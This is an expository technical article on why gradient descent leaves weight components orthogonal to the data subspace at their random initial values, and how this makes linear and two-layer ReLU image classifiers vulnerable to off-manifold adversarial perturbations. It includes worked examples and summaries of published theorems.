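# Why gradient descent leaves off-manifold directions shaped by initialization

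## Low-dimensional data and the two parts of a weight vector

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input that an attacker picks to flip the model's prediction. For example, *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) shows a handwritten 5 with slightly altered background pixels. A person still reads a 5, but the paper's neural network classifies the image as a 3.

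One explanation is that gradient descent changes a network's random initial weights only along directions that occur in the training data. The weights stay random along all other directions, so changing the input in those directions can change the output unpredictably. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer.

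### Inputs, weights and a gradient step

An image with d pixel values is a list of d numbers, or a vector, and can be treated as a point in a d-dimensional input space. MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in 28 × 28 grey pixels, has d = 784. CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs, has d = 3,072. The dot product w · x multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. When it is zero, the vectors are perpendicular, or orthogonal.

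The simplest classifier is a linear model. It holds one weight per pixel, computes w · x, and predicts class +1 or −1 according to the sign. A two-layer ReLU network combines m of these units, where m is the width of the network:

N(x) = u₁σ(w₁ · x) + … + uₘσ(wₘ · x)

The function σ(z) = max(z, 0) is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is active for a given image when its input wᵢ · x is positive; otherwise it contributes nothing. Melamed and colleagues set each output weight uᵢ randomly to 1/√m or −1/√m and keep it fixed, so training changes only the first-layer vectors wᵢ.

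Training reduces a measure of error called the loss. For an image x with label y = ±1, the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−yN(x))), which is close to zero when the output has the right sign and a large magnitude. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to every weight, and a gradient step subtracts a small multiple of it from the weights. For the weight that connects pixel p to neuron i, the derivative on one image is c · x_p, where x_p is the brightness of the pixel. The factor c depends on the slope of the loss, the label, the output weight uᵢ and whether the neuron is active, but not on the pixel.

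The standard practice is to draw each initial weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation β, the initialization scale. Melamed and colleagues use the common choice β = 1/√d, which gives each weight vector a starting length of about 1.

### A pixel that is always black

MNIST centres every digit in the frame by its centre of mass, according to the dataset's home page, *THE MNIST DATABASE*. The corners therefore stay empty. *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) reports that 65 of the 784 pixels are zero in all 70,000 images. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) calls such pixels dead pixels.

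For a dead pixel, x_p = 0 in every training image, so the derivative c · x_p is zero for every neuron at every training step. The weights on that pixel therefore keep exactly the random values they started with. They don't affect the output on ordinary test digits, because the pixel is zero there too.

Suppose someone brightens the pixel to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. With d = 784, the standard β is 1/28, so the input to a typical neuron shifts by only about 0.01. But there are 65 such pixels, and about half of them have a positive weight into any one neuron. If an attacker brightens just those, the small shifts all have the same sign and add up to roughly 0.28, which is large enough to exploit even though the weights are random.

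The data can have no component along a direction even if no pixel is always zero. If two neighbouring pixels had the same brightness in every image, their weights would always receive the same gradient, and the difference between the two weights would keep its random starting value. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* extends the point to any linear dependence among pixels, although it studies Bayesian networks, which draw their weights from a distribution instead of using a single trained set.

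### Splitting the weight vector

Let P be a linear subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional counterpart, always through the origin) that contains every training input. Call its dimension d − ℓ, so that ℓ counts the independent directions perpendicular to it. Any weight vector then splits in exactly one way into a part inside P and a part perpendicular to P:

w = w_P + w_⊥

With dead pixels the split is easy to read off: w_⊥ is the list of weights on the dead pixels. For an image x in P, the orthogonal component drops out, and w · x = w_P · x. For the same image plus a change z perpendicular to P, it comes back:

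w · (x + z) = w_P · x + w_⊥ · z

In a two-dimensional example, one training point of class +1 lies at (1, 0) and one of class −1 at (−1, 0), so P is the horizontal axis. A linear model starts from the random weights (0.2, 0.8). Training raises the first weight, say to 2, and leaves the second at 0.8. A vertical boundary between the classes would be sensible, but the model's boundary is the line 2x₁ + 0.8x₂ = 0, which slants only because of the untrained weight. Both training points are on the correct side. However, moving the point (1, 0) straight down by more than 2.5 changes its predicted class, even though the training data contain no evidence that vertical position affects class.

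The picture shows the mechanism correctly but not the relative size of the move. A move of 2.5 is not small next to an input of length 1, and a sideways move of just over 1 would have the same effect. In high dimension, both the required move and the input length change. With ℓ perpendicular directions, w_⊥ has ℓ random entries, and its length is about β√ℓ, or √(ℓ/d) at the standard scale. The inputs are also longer. Melamed and colleagues consider images of length around √d, which is 28 for MNIST-sized inputs, so a move of 2 or 3 is small by comparison.

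Such a flip is also objectionable because the altered 5 is no closer to any 3 in P than the original was. By Pythagoras, adding z to an image in P increases its distance to every other point of P, whatever that point's class.

### Span, manifold and tangent space

Discussions of "off-manifold" attacks often conflate three objects that coincide only when the data lie on a flat surface. The span of the training data is the set of all linear combinations of the training inputs. The data manifold is the smooth, possibly curved surface on or near which the data lie. Its tangent space at a point is the flat space of directions that run along the surface at that point.

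If the training points fill a circle around the origin in a horizontal plane in three-dimensional space, the manifold is that circle, which has dimension one. The tangent space at any point is the line that touches the circle there. The points span the whole horizontal plane, which has dimension two. From a point on the circle, an off-manifold perturbation can go vertically or radially (towards the centre or away from it). Gradient descent never changes the vertical weights, but it does change the radial ones, because points elsewhere on the circle contribute gradients in that direction. So a direction can be off-manifold at a point and still get trained, and only directions perpendicular to the span are sure to keep their initial weights.

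Images can span many more dimensions than the manifold they lie on. The position of a single bright dot sliding along a row of 28 pixels can be described by one number, but the 28 resulting images span 28 dimensions. The span of the training data can also be smaller than P, since ten training images span at most ten dimensions however large a subspace they came from. Melamed and colleagues avoid the complication of a curved manifold by assuming that the data lie in a linear subspace, where every tangent space is the same, and they describe the curved case as an open problem.

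### How low-dimensional image data are

Principal component analysis (PCA) searches for flat structure by finding perpendicular directions in input space and ranking them by the variance of the data along each one. The explained variance ratio of the first M components is their share of the total variance. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as the usual thresholds for deciding how many components to keep.

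Intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to describe the data. Most methods for estimating it use small neighbourhoods, where a curved surface is nearly flat. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) use the distances from each image to its nearest neighbours. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours inside it on a line and quadruples the number on a sheet. If T_j is the distance from an image to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at that image is the inverse of the average of log(T_k/T_j) over j = 1, …, k − 1. To check the method, they generated artificial dog pictures, letting only ten of the generator's inputs vary, and the estimates settled around ten.

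| Measure | MNIST (d = 784) | CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components for 90% of variance (Melamed and colleagues) | 86 | 98 |
| Principal components for 95% of variance (Melamed and colleagues) | 153 | 216 |
| Local PCA (Haldar and colleagues) | 38 | 9 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 5 (Haldar and colleagues) | 13.4 | 27.7 |
| Ratio of the two nearest distances (Haldar and colleagues) | 14.9 | 31.7 |
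| Nearest neighbours, k from 3 to 20 (Pope and colleagues) | 7 to 13 | 13 to 26 |

All of these figures are far below d, but they vary widely by method. Local PCA gives MNIST the higher dimension of the two datasets, while the neighbour-based methods give it the lower one. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), which estimates the dimension using a diffusion model (a type of image generator), puts MNIST at 97 with a standard deviation of 18, several times the neighbour-based values. The effect of resolution also depends on the method. Haldar and colleagues rescaled photographs of dogs and churches from 64 to 320 pixels a side, which multiplies d by 25, and their neighbour-based estimate rose only from 20.9 to 22.8. The diffusion estimate for MNIST drops from 97 to about 30 when the images shrink to 12 × 12. Pope and colleagues add that nobody can be sure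 that a given dataset resembles a sample from a manifold.

The argument about frozen weights, however, depends on the span of the data, not its local dimension, because gradient descent can only move the weights within that span. The PCA counts come closer to measuring this, but components that carry 90% of the variance don't fully contain the data. Variance is a squared distance, so if 86 components carry 90% of it, the typical MNIST image still lies outside their subspace by about √0.1, or nearly a third, of its typical distance from the average image. The parts of the images outside the subspace produce weaker gradients than the main components do, so the weights still move in those directions, but slowly.

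The full MNIST dataset spans between 644 and 719 dimensions. *Modularity Component Analysis versus Principal Component Analysis* (2015) reports 644 positive eigenvalues for a subset that contains only some of the 1s, 5s and 7s, and adding images cannot shrink the span. The upper limit comes from the 65 dead pixels. ℓ is therefore between 65 and 140, or 8 to 18% of the input dimensions. Treating the 86-component subspace as exact would give ℓ = 698, or 89%. That count includes some 550 to 630 directions in which MNIST varies a little, and a theorem about data that lie exactly in a subspace does not cover them. In their own MNIST experiment, Melamed and colleagues first projected the images onto 32 principal components, which guarantees that the data lie exactly in a subspace.

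### The argument in four premises

1. **The training inputs lie in a proper subspace P of input space**, with dimension d − ℓ and ℓ at least 1. For raw MNIST this holds exactly with a modest ℓ, and only approximately with a large one.
2. **Gradient updates to the first-layer weights stay in the span of the training inputs**, because each image contributes a multiple of itself. That span lies inside P, so w_⊥ keeps its initial value.
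3. **The leftover component is large.** Random initialization gives it a length of about β√ℓ in every neuron, and it must still matter next to the trained part when training stops. Haldar and colleagues contest this premise: they hold that its contribution vanishes if training runs to convergence, and that off-manifold vulnerability has another cause.
4. **A small change perpendicular to P therefore flips the output.** For this, the effects of w_⊥ in the separate neurons have to add up instead of cancelling, and they have to outweigh the output that the network gives on the unchanged image.

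## Linear models: the untrained component and the perturbation it allows

For a linear model, f(x) = w · x, we can prove in a few lines of algebra that training never changes w_⊥. A few more lines give the final weights and the length of the shortest off-manifold perturbation that flips the prediction.

### Why w_⊥ never changes

Take n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ, all in P, and a loss that depends on the weights only through the outputs w · xᵢ. The squared, logistic and hinge losses all have this form. By the chain rule, the gradient of the total loss is

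∇L(w) = g₁x₁ + … + gₙxₙ

where gᵢ is the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the model's output. Each gᵢ is a single number. It varies from step to step, but it only stretches, shrinks or reverses xᵢ.

Now let v be any vector perpendicular to P, so that v · xᵢ = 0 for every i. After a gradient step of size η,

v · w_new = v · w − η(g₁ v · x₁ + … + gₙ v · xₙ) = v · w

The step does not change the component of w along v. This is true for all ℓ independent directions perpendicular to P and for every step, so w_⊥ keeps its initial value throughout training. The result holds for any labels and any step size, whether or not training converges.

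Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) give this argument in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* and extend it to minibatch training, which computes each gradient from a random subset of the examples. Each minibatch gradient is still a weighted sum of training inputs. Momentum adds a multiple of the previous step to each new one. The first step is a weighted sum of inputs, so every later step is too. The same holds for Nesterov's version of momentum, which evaluates the gradient slightly ahead of the current weights, because the gradient at any point is a weighted sum of inputs. Gunasekar and colleagues state their momentum result for weights that start at zero, but w_⊥ stays constant from any starting weights as long as there is no momentum at the start.

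The proof fails for any update that isn't a sum of multiples of the training inputs. Weight decay subtracts a multiple of w, and the Adam optimizer rescales each coordinate separately, so both can change w_⊥.

### Where training ends under squared loss

Suppose the training inputs span P and at least one weight vector w fits every label exactly. Then infinitely many weight vectors do, because adding any v perpendicular to P to w leaves every output w · xᵢ unchanged. Only one of these solutions lies in P. Two solutions in P would differ by a vector that is in P and perpendicular to every training input, and only the zero vector is both.

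We call this solution w*. Every other solution is w* + v for some v perpendicular to P, and by Pythagoras ‖w* + v‖² = ‖w*‖² + ‖v‖². So w* is the shortest solution, usually called the minimum-norm solution.

With a small enough step size, gradient descent on the squared loss converges to a solution. It cannot change w_⊥, so it can only converge to the one that has the initial orthogonal component:

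w_∞ = w* + w_⊥(0)

*Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) derives the same formula for a wider class of models that apply a fixed function to w · x. w_∞ is also the solution closest to the initial weights, because every solution has the same component inside P and w_∞ keeps the initial component perpendicular to P. The formula still holds if the labels contain noise and no weight vector fits them all, with w* as the least-squares solution inside P.

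Textbooks often use this result to explain why gradient descent finds simple solutions. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) starts the weights at zero, so w_⊥(0) = 0 and training ends at w* itself. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) argues more loosely that an orthogonal component that starts small stays small, so gradient descent selects the minimum-norm solution. But at the standard initialization scale, the orthogonal component has length √(ℓ/d), which is close to 1 when the data dimension is far below d. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) points out that gradient descent can reach any solution from a suitable starting vector. A random starting vector also determines which solution it reaches, but arbitrarily. A small ridge penalty (the regression version of weight decay) removes this dependence on the starting vector. *Mathematical theory of deep learning*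 (2024) shows that gradient descent then ends close to w* from any starting point, at a distance proportional to the penalty.

When the classes are separable, w_P grows without bound under the logistic loss, but w_⊥ still stays constant.

### The normal derivative in linear regression

*Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) uses linear regression to introduce its study of deeper networks. The paper examines a change in the data rather than an attack. A model trained on inputs from one subspace may later have to handle inputs from a slightly different one.

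They choose coordinates so that the first d − ℓ entries of an input, x_P, describe its position inside P and the last ℓ entries, x_⊥, its position perpendicular to P. Rotating the coordinates costs nothing, since a vector of independent normal weights with equal variance has the same distribution after any rotation. The labels depend only on x_P, so the ideal model would ignore x_⊥ altogether. On noiseless training data x_⊥ is always zero, so its entries behave like dead pixels and their weights keep their initial values. The trained model is

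f(x) = w* · x_P + w_⊥(0) · x_⊥

The trained model's normal derivative, the rate at which the output changes as the input moves perpendicular to P, is therefore w_⊥(0). For an input at distance ‖x_⊥‖ from P, the output can differ from the output at the nearest point of P by up to ‖w_⊥(0)‖ · ‖x_⊥‖. More data from the same subspace would improve w* if the labels were noisy, but would not reduce this error.

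### Two seeds that agree on every data point

A regression problem in the plane has two training examples, the input (1, 0) with label 1 and the input (−2, 0) with label −2. P is the horizontal axis. Two runs use different random seeds, so they start from different weights. The loss is half the sum of squared errors, and the step size is 0.1.

For seed A, which starts at (0.3, 0.9), the outputs are 0.3 and −0.6, so the errors are −0.7 and 1.4. The gradient is −0.7 × (1, 0) + 1.4 × (−2, 0) = (−3.5, 0), and the first step moves the weights to (0.65, 0.9). Each further step halves the distance between the first weight and 1.

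| | Seed A | Seed B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | (0.3, 0.9) | (−0.5, −0.7) |
| After one step | (0.65, 0.9) | (0.25, −0.7) |
| After two steps | (0.825, 0.9) | (0.625, −0.7) |
| Limit | (1, 0.9) | (1, −0.7) |
| Output at (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Output at (1, 1.5) | 2.35 | −0.05 |
| Output at (1, −1.5) | −0.35 | 2.05 |

In the limit, the two models give identical outputs at every point on the horizontal axis, including points that neither was trained on, so no test set drawn from that axis can distinguish them. Above and below the axis they differ in sign, and the data give no reason to prefer either one.

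### Bias terms and data that miss the origin

Most linear models include a bias b, a trained constant added to the output, so that f(x) = w · x + b. The gradient for w is still a weighted sum of training inputs, so w_⊥ does not change during training.

Gradient descent can change the weights along an off-manifold direction when the data lie in an affine set, which is a flat set that need not pass through the origin. Suppose one pixel is white, with value 1, in every training image. Darkening it is an off-manifold perturbation, because the pixel does not vary across the data. Training still changes its weight. The weight receives the gradient g₁ + … + gₙ, which is also the gradient of the bias, so the two change by equal amounts and only their difference keeps its initial value. More generally, an affine set of dimension k that misses the origin spans k + 1 dimensions. The additional dimension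 is the direction from the origin to the set, and gradient descent adjusts the weights along it even though the data do not vary along it.

Preprocessing can therefore change which directions freeze. If a program subtracts the average image from every image, the white pixel becomes zero everywhere and its weight freezes. If it subtracts one overall average brightness from every pixel, the 65 dead pixels of MNIST all take the same non-zero value. Their weights then receive identical gradients, so training changes their sum and leaves the other 64 independent directions frozen. If an attacker brightens some of these pixels and darkens others by the same total, the resulting change in the model's output still depends only on the initial weights.

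### The smallest orthogonal perturbation

For an input x in P and a perturbation z perpendicular to P, the output of the trained model is f(x + z) = f(x) + w_⊥ · z. To bring it to zero, w_⊥ · z must equal −f(x). A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so z must have a length of at least

‖z‖ = |f(x)| / ‖w_⊥‖

The perturbation z = −f(x) w_⊥ / ‖w_⊥‖² has this length and moves x onto the decision boundary. A longer perturbation in the same direction flips the prediction. Only the sign of this direction depends on x, so −w_⊥ is a universal perturbation direction for all inputs that the model puts in class +1, and w_⊥ is one for all inputs it puts in class −1.

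The MNIST experiment by Melamed and colleagues has d = 784 and a data subspace of 32 dimensions, so ℓ = 752. If the initial weights have variance 1/784, w_⊥ has length about √(752/784) ≈ 0.98. An output of f(x) = 5 corresponds to a predicted probability of 99.3% under logistic loss. The smallest orthogonal perturbation that brings this output to 0 has length 5/0.98 ≈ 5.1, which is 18% of the input's length if the average squared pixel value is 1 and the input therefore has length 28. This result depends little on the random seed, because with 752 random entries the length of w_⊥ varies by only about 3%.

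An attacker who stays inside P instead needs a perturbation of length |f(x)| / ‖w_P‖, and one free to move in any direction needs |f(x)| / ‖w‖. The numbers above do not determine ‖w_P‖, but it must be at least 5/28 ≈ 0.18 to produce an output of 5 on an input of length 28.

| Length of w_P | Distance to the boundary inside P | Distance perpendicular to P | Distance in the best direction overall |
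|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 28 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| 0.98 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 2.2 |

When the trained component is much shorter than the frozen one, the boundary is much closer perpendicular to P than within it, and the best overall direction is almost entirely off-manifold. When the trained component is longer, the boundary is closer within P. A frozen component therefore guarantees an off-manifold adversarial example within |f(x)| / ‖w_⊥‖ of x, in a direction unrelated to the classes, but the nearest adversarial example is not necessarily off-manifold.

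At the standard scale the formula becomes |f(x)| √(d/ℓ). Dividing by an input length of √d gives |f(x)| / √ℓ, so for a given output the relative size of the perturbation depends only on the number of frozen directions. The exact span of raw MNIST leaves between 65 and 140 directions frozen, so an output of 5 requires a perturbation of length 12 to 17, which is 42 to 62% of the input's length. For colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, d is 150,528. If half of those directions were frozen, a perturbation of about 1.8% of the input's length would be enough for the same output.

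### Random noise of the same length

An attacker who knows the weights can compute w_⊥. Suppose instead that z is a random perturbation of length 5.1 perpendicular to P. Only its component along w_⊥ affects the output. The squares of its components in the 752 perpendicular directions add up to the square of its length, so a typical component is 1/√752, or about 1/27, of that length. The output therefore moves by around 0.18, up or down, compared with 5 for a perturbation of the same length in the worst-case direction. Random noise would have to be about 140 long, five times the length of the image, to shift the output by 5 in a typical draw, and even then fewer than one draw in five would flip the prediction.

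This is why a model can be vulnerable to an attacker yet stable under ordinary random disturbances. Drawings in two or three dimensions are misleading here. The two-seed example has only one perpendicular direction, so half of all perpendicular moves go the wrong way.

Linear models trained from different seeds have independent random frozen components, which are nearly perpendicular in high dimension. A perturbation that flips the prediction of the model from seed A therefore acts like random noise on the model from seed B, shifting its output by about 0.18 instead of 5. If an off-manifold perturbation does transfer between independently initialized linear models, the frozen weights cannot be the reason.

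### Fewer examples than dimensions

If there are fewer training examples (n) than input dimensions (d), the training inputs span at most n dimensions, so at least d − n directions stay frozen, even if the data distribution fills the whole input space. In *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, Advani and Saxe (2017) worked out how these frozen directions affect ordinary test error.

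In their set-up, a linear "teacher" with random weights labels random inputs, and a linear "student" learns from n of these examples by gradient descent on the squared error. The inputs have independent normal entries of variance 1/d in all d dimensions, which makes them about 1 long. Advani and Saxe follow the student's weight along each principal direction of the training inputs separately. Without label noise, its distance from the teacher's weight at time t is

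w(t) − w_teacher = (w(0) − w_teacher) e^(−λt/τ)

where τ sets the learning speed and λ, the eigenvalue, measures how strongly the training inputs vary along that direction. If λ is large the gap closes quickly, and if λ is small it closes slowly. If λ = 0 the exponential equals 1 forever. Advani and Saxe call these directions the frozen subspace, and for n < d they make up a fraction 1 − n/d of the total. The published version, by Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020), adds that every individual weight typically does change during learning. The frozen directions only become visible after rotating to the principal directions, so looking for pixels whose weights never moved would miss them.

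New inputs in this set-up have components in every direction, including the frozen ones. There the student's weights are still random and have nothing to do with the teacher's. If the teacher's weights have variance 1 and the student's initial weights have variance β², the squared gap in a frozen direction averages 1 + β². The test error after long training on noiseless labels is therefore

(1 − n/d)(1 + β²)

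With half as many examples as dimensions, the error is 0.5 for a student that starts at zero, 1 for a student with β = 1, and 2.5 for a student with β = 2. At β = 1, the trained student does no better than a model that always outputs zero, which also has an error of 1. Because the inputs here have length 1, β = 1 produces the same typical initial output as the standard scale 1/√d does on inputs of length √d.

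When n > d, there is no frozen subspace, and in the low-noise limit the initial weights no longer affect the error. When n is about equal to d, no direction is exactly frozen, but the weights change so slowly along some directions that large initial weights still increase the error. With noisy labels, training has to stop early to avoid fitting the noise, so it ends before the influence of the initial weights has faded.

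Scarce data complicate the argument about manifolds because they also leave some weights frozen at initialization, but with different effects. When data are scarce, the frozen weights raise the ordinary test error, so measuring that error can reveal the problem, and training can be restarted from smaller weights. When the data lie in a subspace P, the test inputs lie in it too, and the frozen weights perpendicular to P have no effect on test error, whatever the value of β. More data help only against scarcity, since they can extend the span of the training inputs until it fills P but never beyond it. A perturbation in a direction that is frozen only because examples are scarce may also lead towards genuine examples of the other class, whereas off-manifold flips are so objectionable because they change the prediction without moving the input towards such examples.

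Both kinds of frozen direction occur together when the data lie in P and n is smaller than d − ℓ. He et al. rule this out by assuming that the training inputs span all of P. In the standard image datasets, frozen directions at the input layer must come from the structure of the images rather than from a shortage of them. MNIST, for example, has tens of thousands of images but only 784 pixels per image.

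A shortage of training examples can matter again in wide networks. Advani and colleagues also trained networks with a fixed, random first layer, so that only the output weights learn. Such a network is a linear model whose inputs are the activations of the hidden neurons. Their largest simulation had 16,326 hidden neurons and 300 training examples, so training leaves the output weights unchanged along at least 16,026 directions.

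### Boundary tilting

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) gives an earlier account of off-manifold vulnerability in linear models, with the same geometry but a different cause. A class boundary extends beyond the surface on which the data lie. If the boundary is strongly tilted towards that surface, it separates the classes well but still passes close to every data point.

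Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt against the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. Its weight vector points from one class average to the other. The deviation angle is the angle between this vector and the weight vector of the classifier under study. To define the strength of adversarial examples, they reflect the average image of one class across the classifier's boundary. The strength is zero if the reflection lands on the average of the other class, and it approaches its maximum of 90 degrees if the boundary is so close that the reflection hardly moves the image. When the boundary passes near the midpoint between the two averages, the strength equals the deviation angle.

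Tilting a boundary towards a direction in which the data have no variance multiplies every data point's score by the same positive factor, so no point changes class, however close the boundary comes to the data. If the data have a little variance in that direction, very few points change class. In one of their calculations, the variance along the tilting direction is a millionth of the variance perpendicular to it, and increasing the tilt from 10% to 90% of a right angle reclassifies only 0.2% of the data.

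Frozen weights tilt the weight vector out of P in this way. The tangent of the tilt angle is ‖w_⊥‖ / ‖w_P‖, so the angle is 63 degrees when ‖w_⊥‖ = 0.98 and ‖w_P‖ = 0.5.

Tanay and Griffin, however, attribute strong tilting to overfitting. They trained support vector machines (SVMs), linear classifiers that look for the widest gap between two classes, to separate the 3s and 7s of MNIST at seven levels of regularization. The deviation angle rose from about 4 degrees under the strongest regularization to about 83 degrees under weak regularization, and test error was lowest at an intermediate level. They then sorted the 783 directions perpendicular to the centroid classifier's weight vector by variance and divided them into 27 groups of 29. As regularization weakened, the weights shifted into low-variance groups, but never into the last five, where the data are flat, which they explain by saying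 that overfitting requires some variance.

That finding depends on the SVM's penalty on the length of its weights. A component in a flat direction adds length without improving the fit, so the SVM solution has none. Gradient descent from standard random weights would leave a component of length about √(145/784) ≈ 0.43 in those 145 flat directions, even without overfitting.

Tanay and Griffin constructed a classification problem to have no adversarial examples. In each 100 × 100 pixel image, the left half is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class learns nearly equal weights on the right half and weights near zero on the left. Moving an image to the SVM's decision boundary requires turning the right half grey, which a person would also judge to be halfway between the classes.

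A linear model with a bias, trained by gradient descent to output −1 and +1, learns the same rule and classifies every unperturbed image correctly, but it keeps its initial weights in some directions. The 5,000 pixels on the right are always equal to each other, so their weights receive equal gradients, and 4,999 independent differences between these weights stay frozen. At the standard scale β = 0.01, the frozen component has length 0.01 × √4,999 ≈ 0.71, while the trained component has length 2/√5,000 ≈ 0.03. Turning the right half grey is a change of length 35, but a perturbation of length 1.4 perpendicular to the data is enough to reach the boundary. It changes the pixels on the right by about 0.02 each, assuming that pixel values may go slightly below 0 or above 1.

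Tanay and Griffin also dispute that high dimension by itself makes linear models vulnerable. When they enlarged the MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, the perturbation needed to misclassify 99% of the test digits grew from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the side of the image, so the attack was no less visible. Their objection holds for trained weights, which form much the same pattern at either resolution, but not for frozen weights. Enlarging an image by interpolation adds pixels without adding data dimensions, so ℓ grows and the relative perturbation |f(x)| / √ℓ shrinks. The experiment could not have shown this, because an SVM has no frozen component and because Tanay and Griffin added random noise to every pixel, which leaves no direction flat.

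The two causes have different effects in a linear model. A frozen component varies with the random seed, disappears if the weights start at zero and has no effect on test error. A tilt caused by overfitting comes from the training data, so it recurs across seeds, remains even if the weights start at zero and tends to come with a gap between training and test error.

A large tilt can also come from the training data while test error stays low. Tanay and Griffin trained an SVM on MNIST digits after PCA whitening, which rescales every principal direction to the same variance. Rounding errors had left traces of variance in directions that should have had none, and the rescaling magnified them until they dominated the SVM's weights. The SVM had a test error of 1.5%, but a change of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could flip a prediction. An SVM has no random starting weights to retain, so off-manifold vulnerability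 alone is not evidence that initialization caused it.

Adversarial training, which trains the model on perturbed inputs, should counter both kinds of tilt. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that it removes tilting along directions of low variance. For frozen weights in a linear model, this follows from the update rule. The worst perturbation of length ε for an example with label y is −εy w/‖w‖, which has a component along w_⊥. The perturbed input therefore lies outside P, and the conservation proof no longer applies. A gradient step on this input changes w_⊥ by −ηε|g| w_⊥/‖w‖, where g is the derivative of the loss at the perturbed input. This change opposes w_⊥, so with small steps w_⊥ shrinks as long as g is nonzero.

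## Two-layer ReLU networks: large orthogonal gradients and a universal perturbation

In a linear model, a perturbation z perpendicular to P changes the output by w_⊥ · z for every image. In a two-layer ReLU network, z reaches the output through m neurons, each of which passes it on or blocks it depending on the image and the neuron's trained parameters. So even if every neuron keeps a random orthogonal component, it isn't obvious that these components add up to a change large enough to flip the prediction.

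Melamed and colleagues prove a lower bound on how steeply the output changes perpendicular to P (Theorem 4.1) and construct a perturbation that flips the prediction (Theorem 5.1). Both theorems concern the two-layer network defined earlier, with initialization scale β = 1/√d and output weights fixed at ±1/√m. Gradient descent, with or without minibatches, trains the first layer on the logistic loss. The training inputs must lie in P, but their number, arrangement and labels are arbitrary, and training may stop at any time.

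### What training changes in each neuron

On a training example x with label y, the gradient of the loss for the weight vector of neuron i is

−y uᵢ x / (1 + e^(yN(x)))

if the neuron is active on x, and zero if it isn't. Everything except x in this expression is a single number, so the argument for linear models applies to each neuron separately. The orthogonal component, written wᵢ⊥ from here on, keeps its initial value. *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) derives the same result for the first layer of a deep network without ReLUs, where only weight decay changes the orthogonal part.

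A ReLU neuron learns only from the examples that activate it, so its weights move only within the span of those examples, which can be much smaller than the span of the whole training set. If no training image ever activates a neuron, its entire weight vector stays at its random initialization.

Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analyse what may be the smallest example of this. Their network has two neurons with trained biases and output weights +1 and −1, and is trained on two points on a line, −1 and 1, with opposite labels. Treating the bias as a weight on a constant input of 1 turns these points into (−1, 1) and (1, 1). These inputs span the plane, so the dataset as a whole leaves no direction untrained, but each neuron ends up active on only one of them. From then on, the first neuron's weight and bias grow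 by the same amount, so their difference never changes. For the second neuron, the sum of the weight and bias never changes.

These two leftover constants shift the decision boundary away from its ideal position at 0. The shift equals a constant set by the initial weights, divided by a difference of weights that grows like ln(t), where t is the number of training steps. It therefore shrinks only as 1/ln(t), so squaring the number of steps halves it. An initial value can thus affect the boundary for a very long time, even in a direction that the data cover.

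### The slope perpendicular to the data

For an image x in P, the gradient of the output with respect to the input is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the active neurons. Its orthogonal part is

g_⊥ = the sum of uᵢwᵢ⊥ over the k neurons active on x

Each vector in this sum is random, but training determines which ones enter it. If that selection depended on the vectors wᵢ⊥, we could not treat the sum as random, because training might, for example, activate neurons whose orthogonal components cancel.

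Melamed and colleagues rule this out with an independence argument. As in the linear case, they first rotate the coordinates so that the first d − ℓ axes span P. The rotation doesn't affect the result, because training on rotated data from rotated initial weights gives the same network, rotated, at every step. The last ℓ entries of each weight vector are then wᵢ⊥, and they are independent of the first d − ℓ. Every training input is zero in the last ℓ coordinates, so these entries never influence an output, a gradient or a step during training. They also don't influence whether a neuron is active on x. The selected vectors wᵢ⊥ are therefore still independent normal vectors with variance 1/d after training.

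The rest is a short calculation. Each uᵢwᵢ⊥ has ℓ entries of variance 1/(md), so the sum of k of them has entries of variance k/(md), and its squared length averages kℓ/(md). By a standard tail bound, the squared length falls below half its average with probability at most e^(−ℓ/16). With at least the remaining probability,

‖g_⊥‖ ≥ √(kℓ / (2md))

The estimate depends only on the fraction of active neurons, k/m, and the fraction of orthogonal directions, ℓ/d, not on the width itself. A companion theorem gives an upper bound of the same form that is twice as large, so the estimate is tight up to a small constant.

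The table shows the values for d = 784 with half of the neurons active. The last column gives the perturbation length, as a share of an input length of 28, that would bring an output of 5 to zero if the typical slope stayed constant.

| Data | ℓ | Typical slope | Guaranteed slope | Chance of failure at most | Length for an output of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST on 32 principal components | 752 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 4 × 10⁻²¹ | 26% |
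| Raw MNIST, largest possible ℓ | 140 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.0002 | 60% |
| Raw MNIST, smallest possible ℓ | 65 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 88% |

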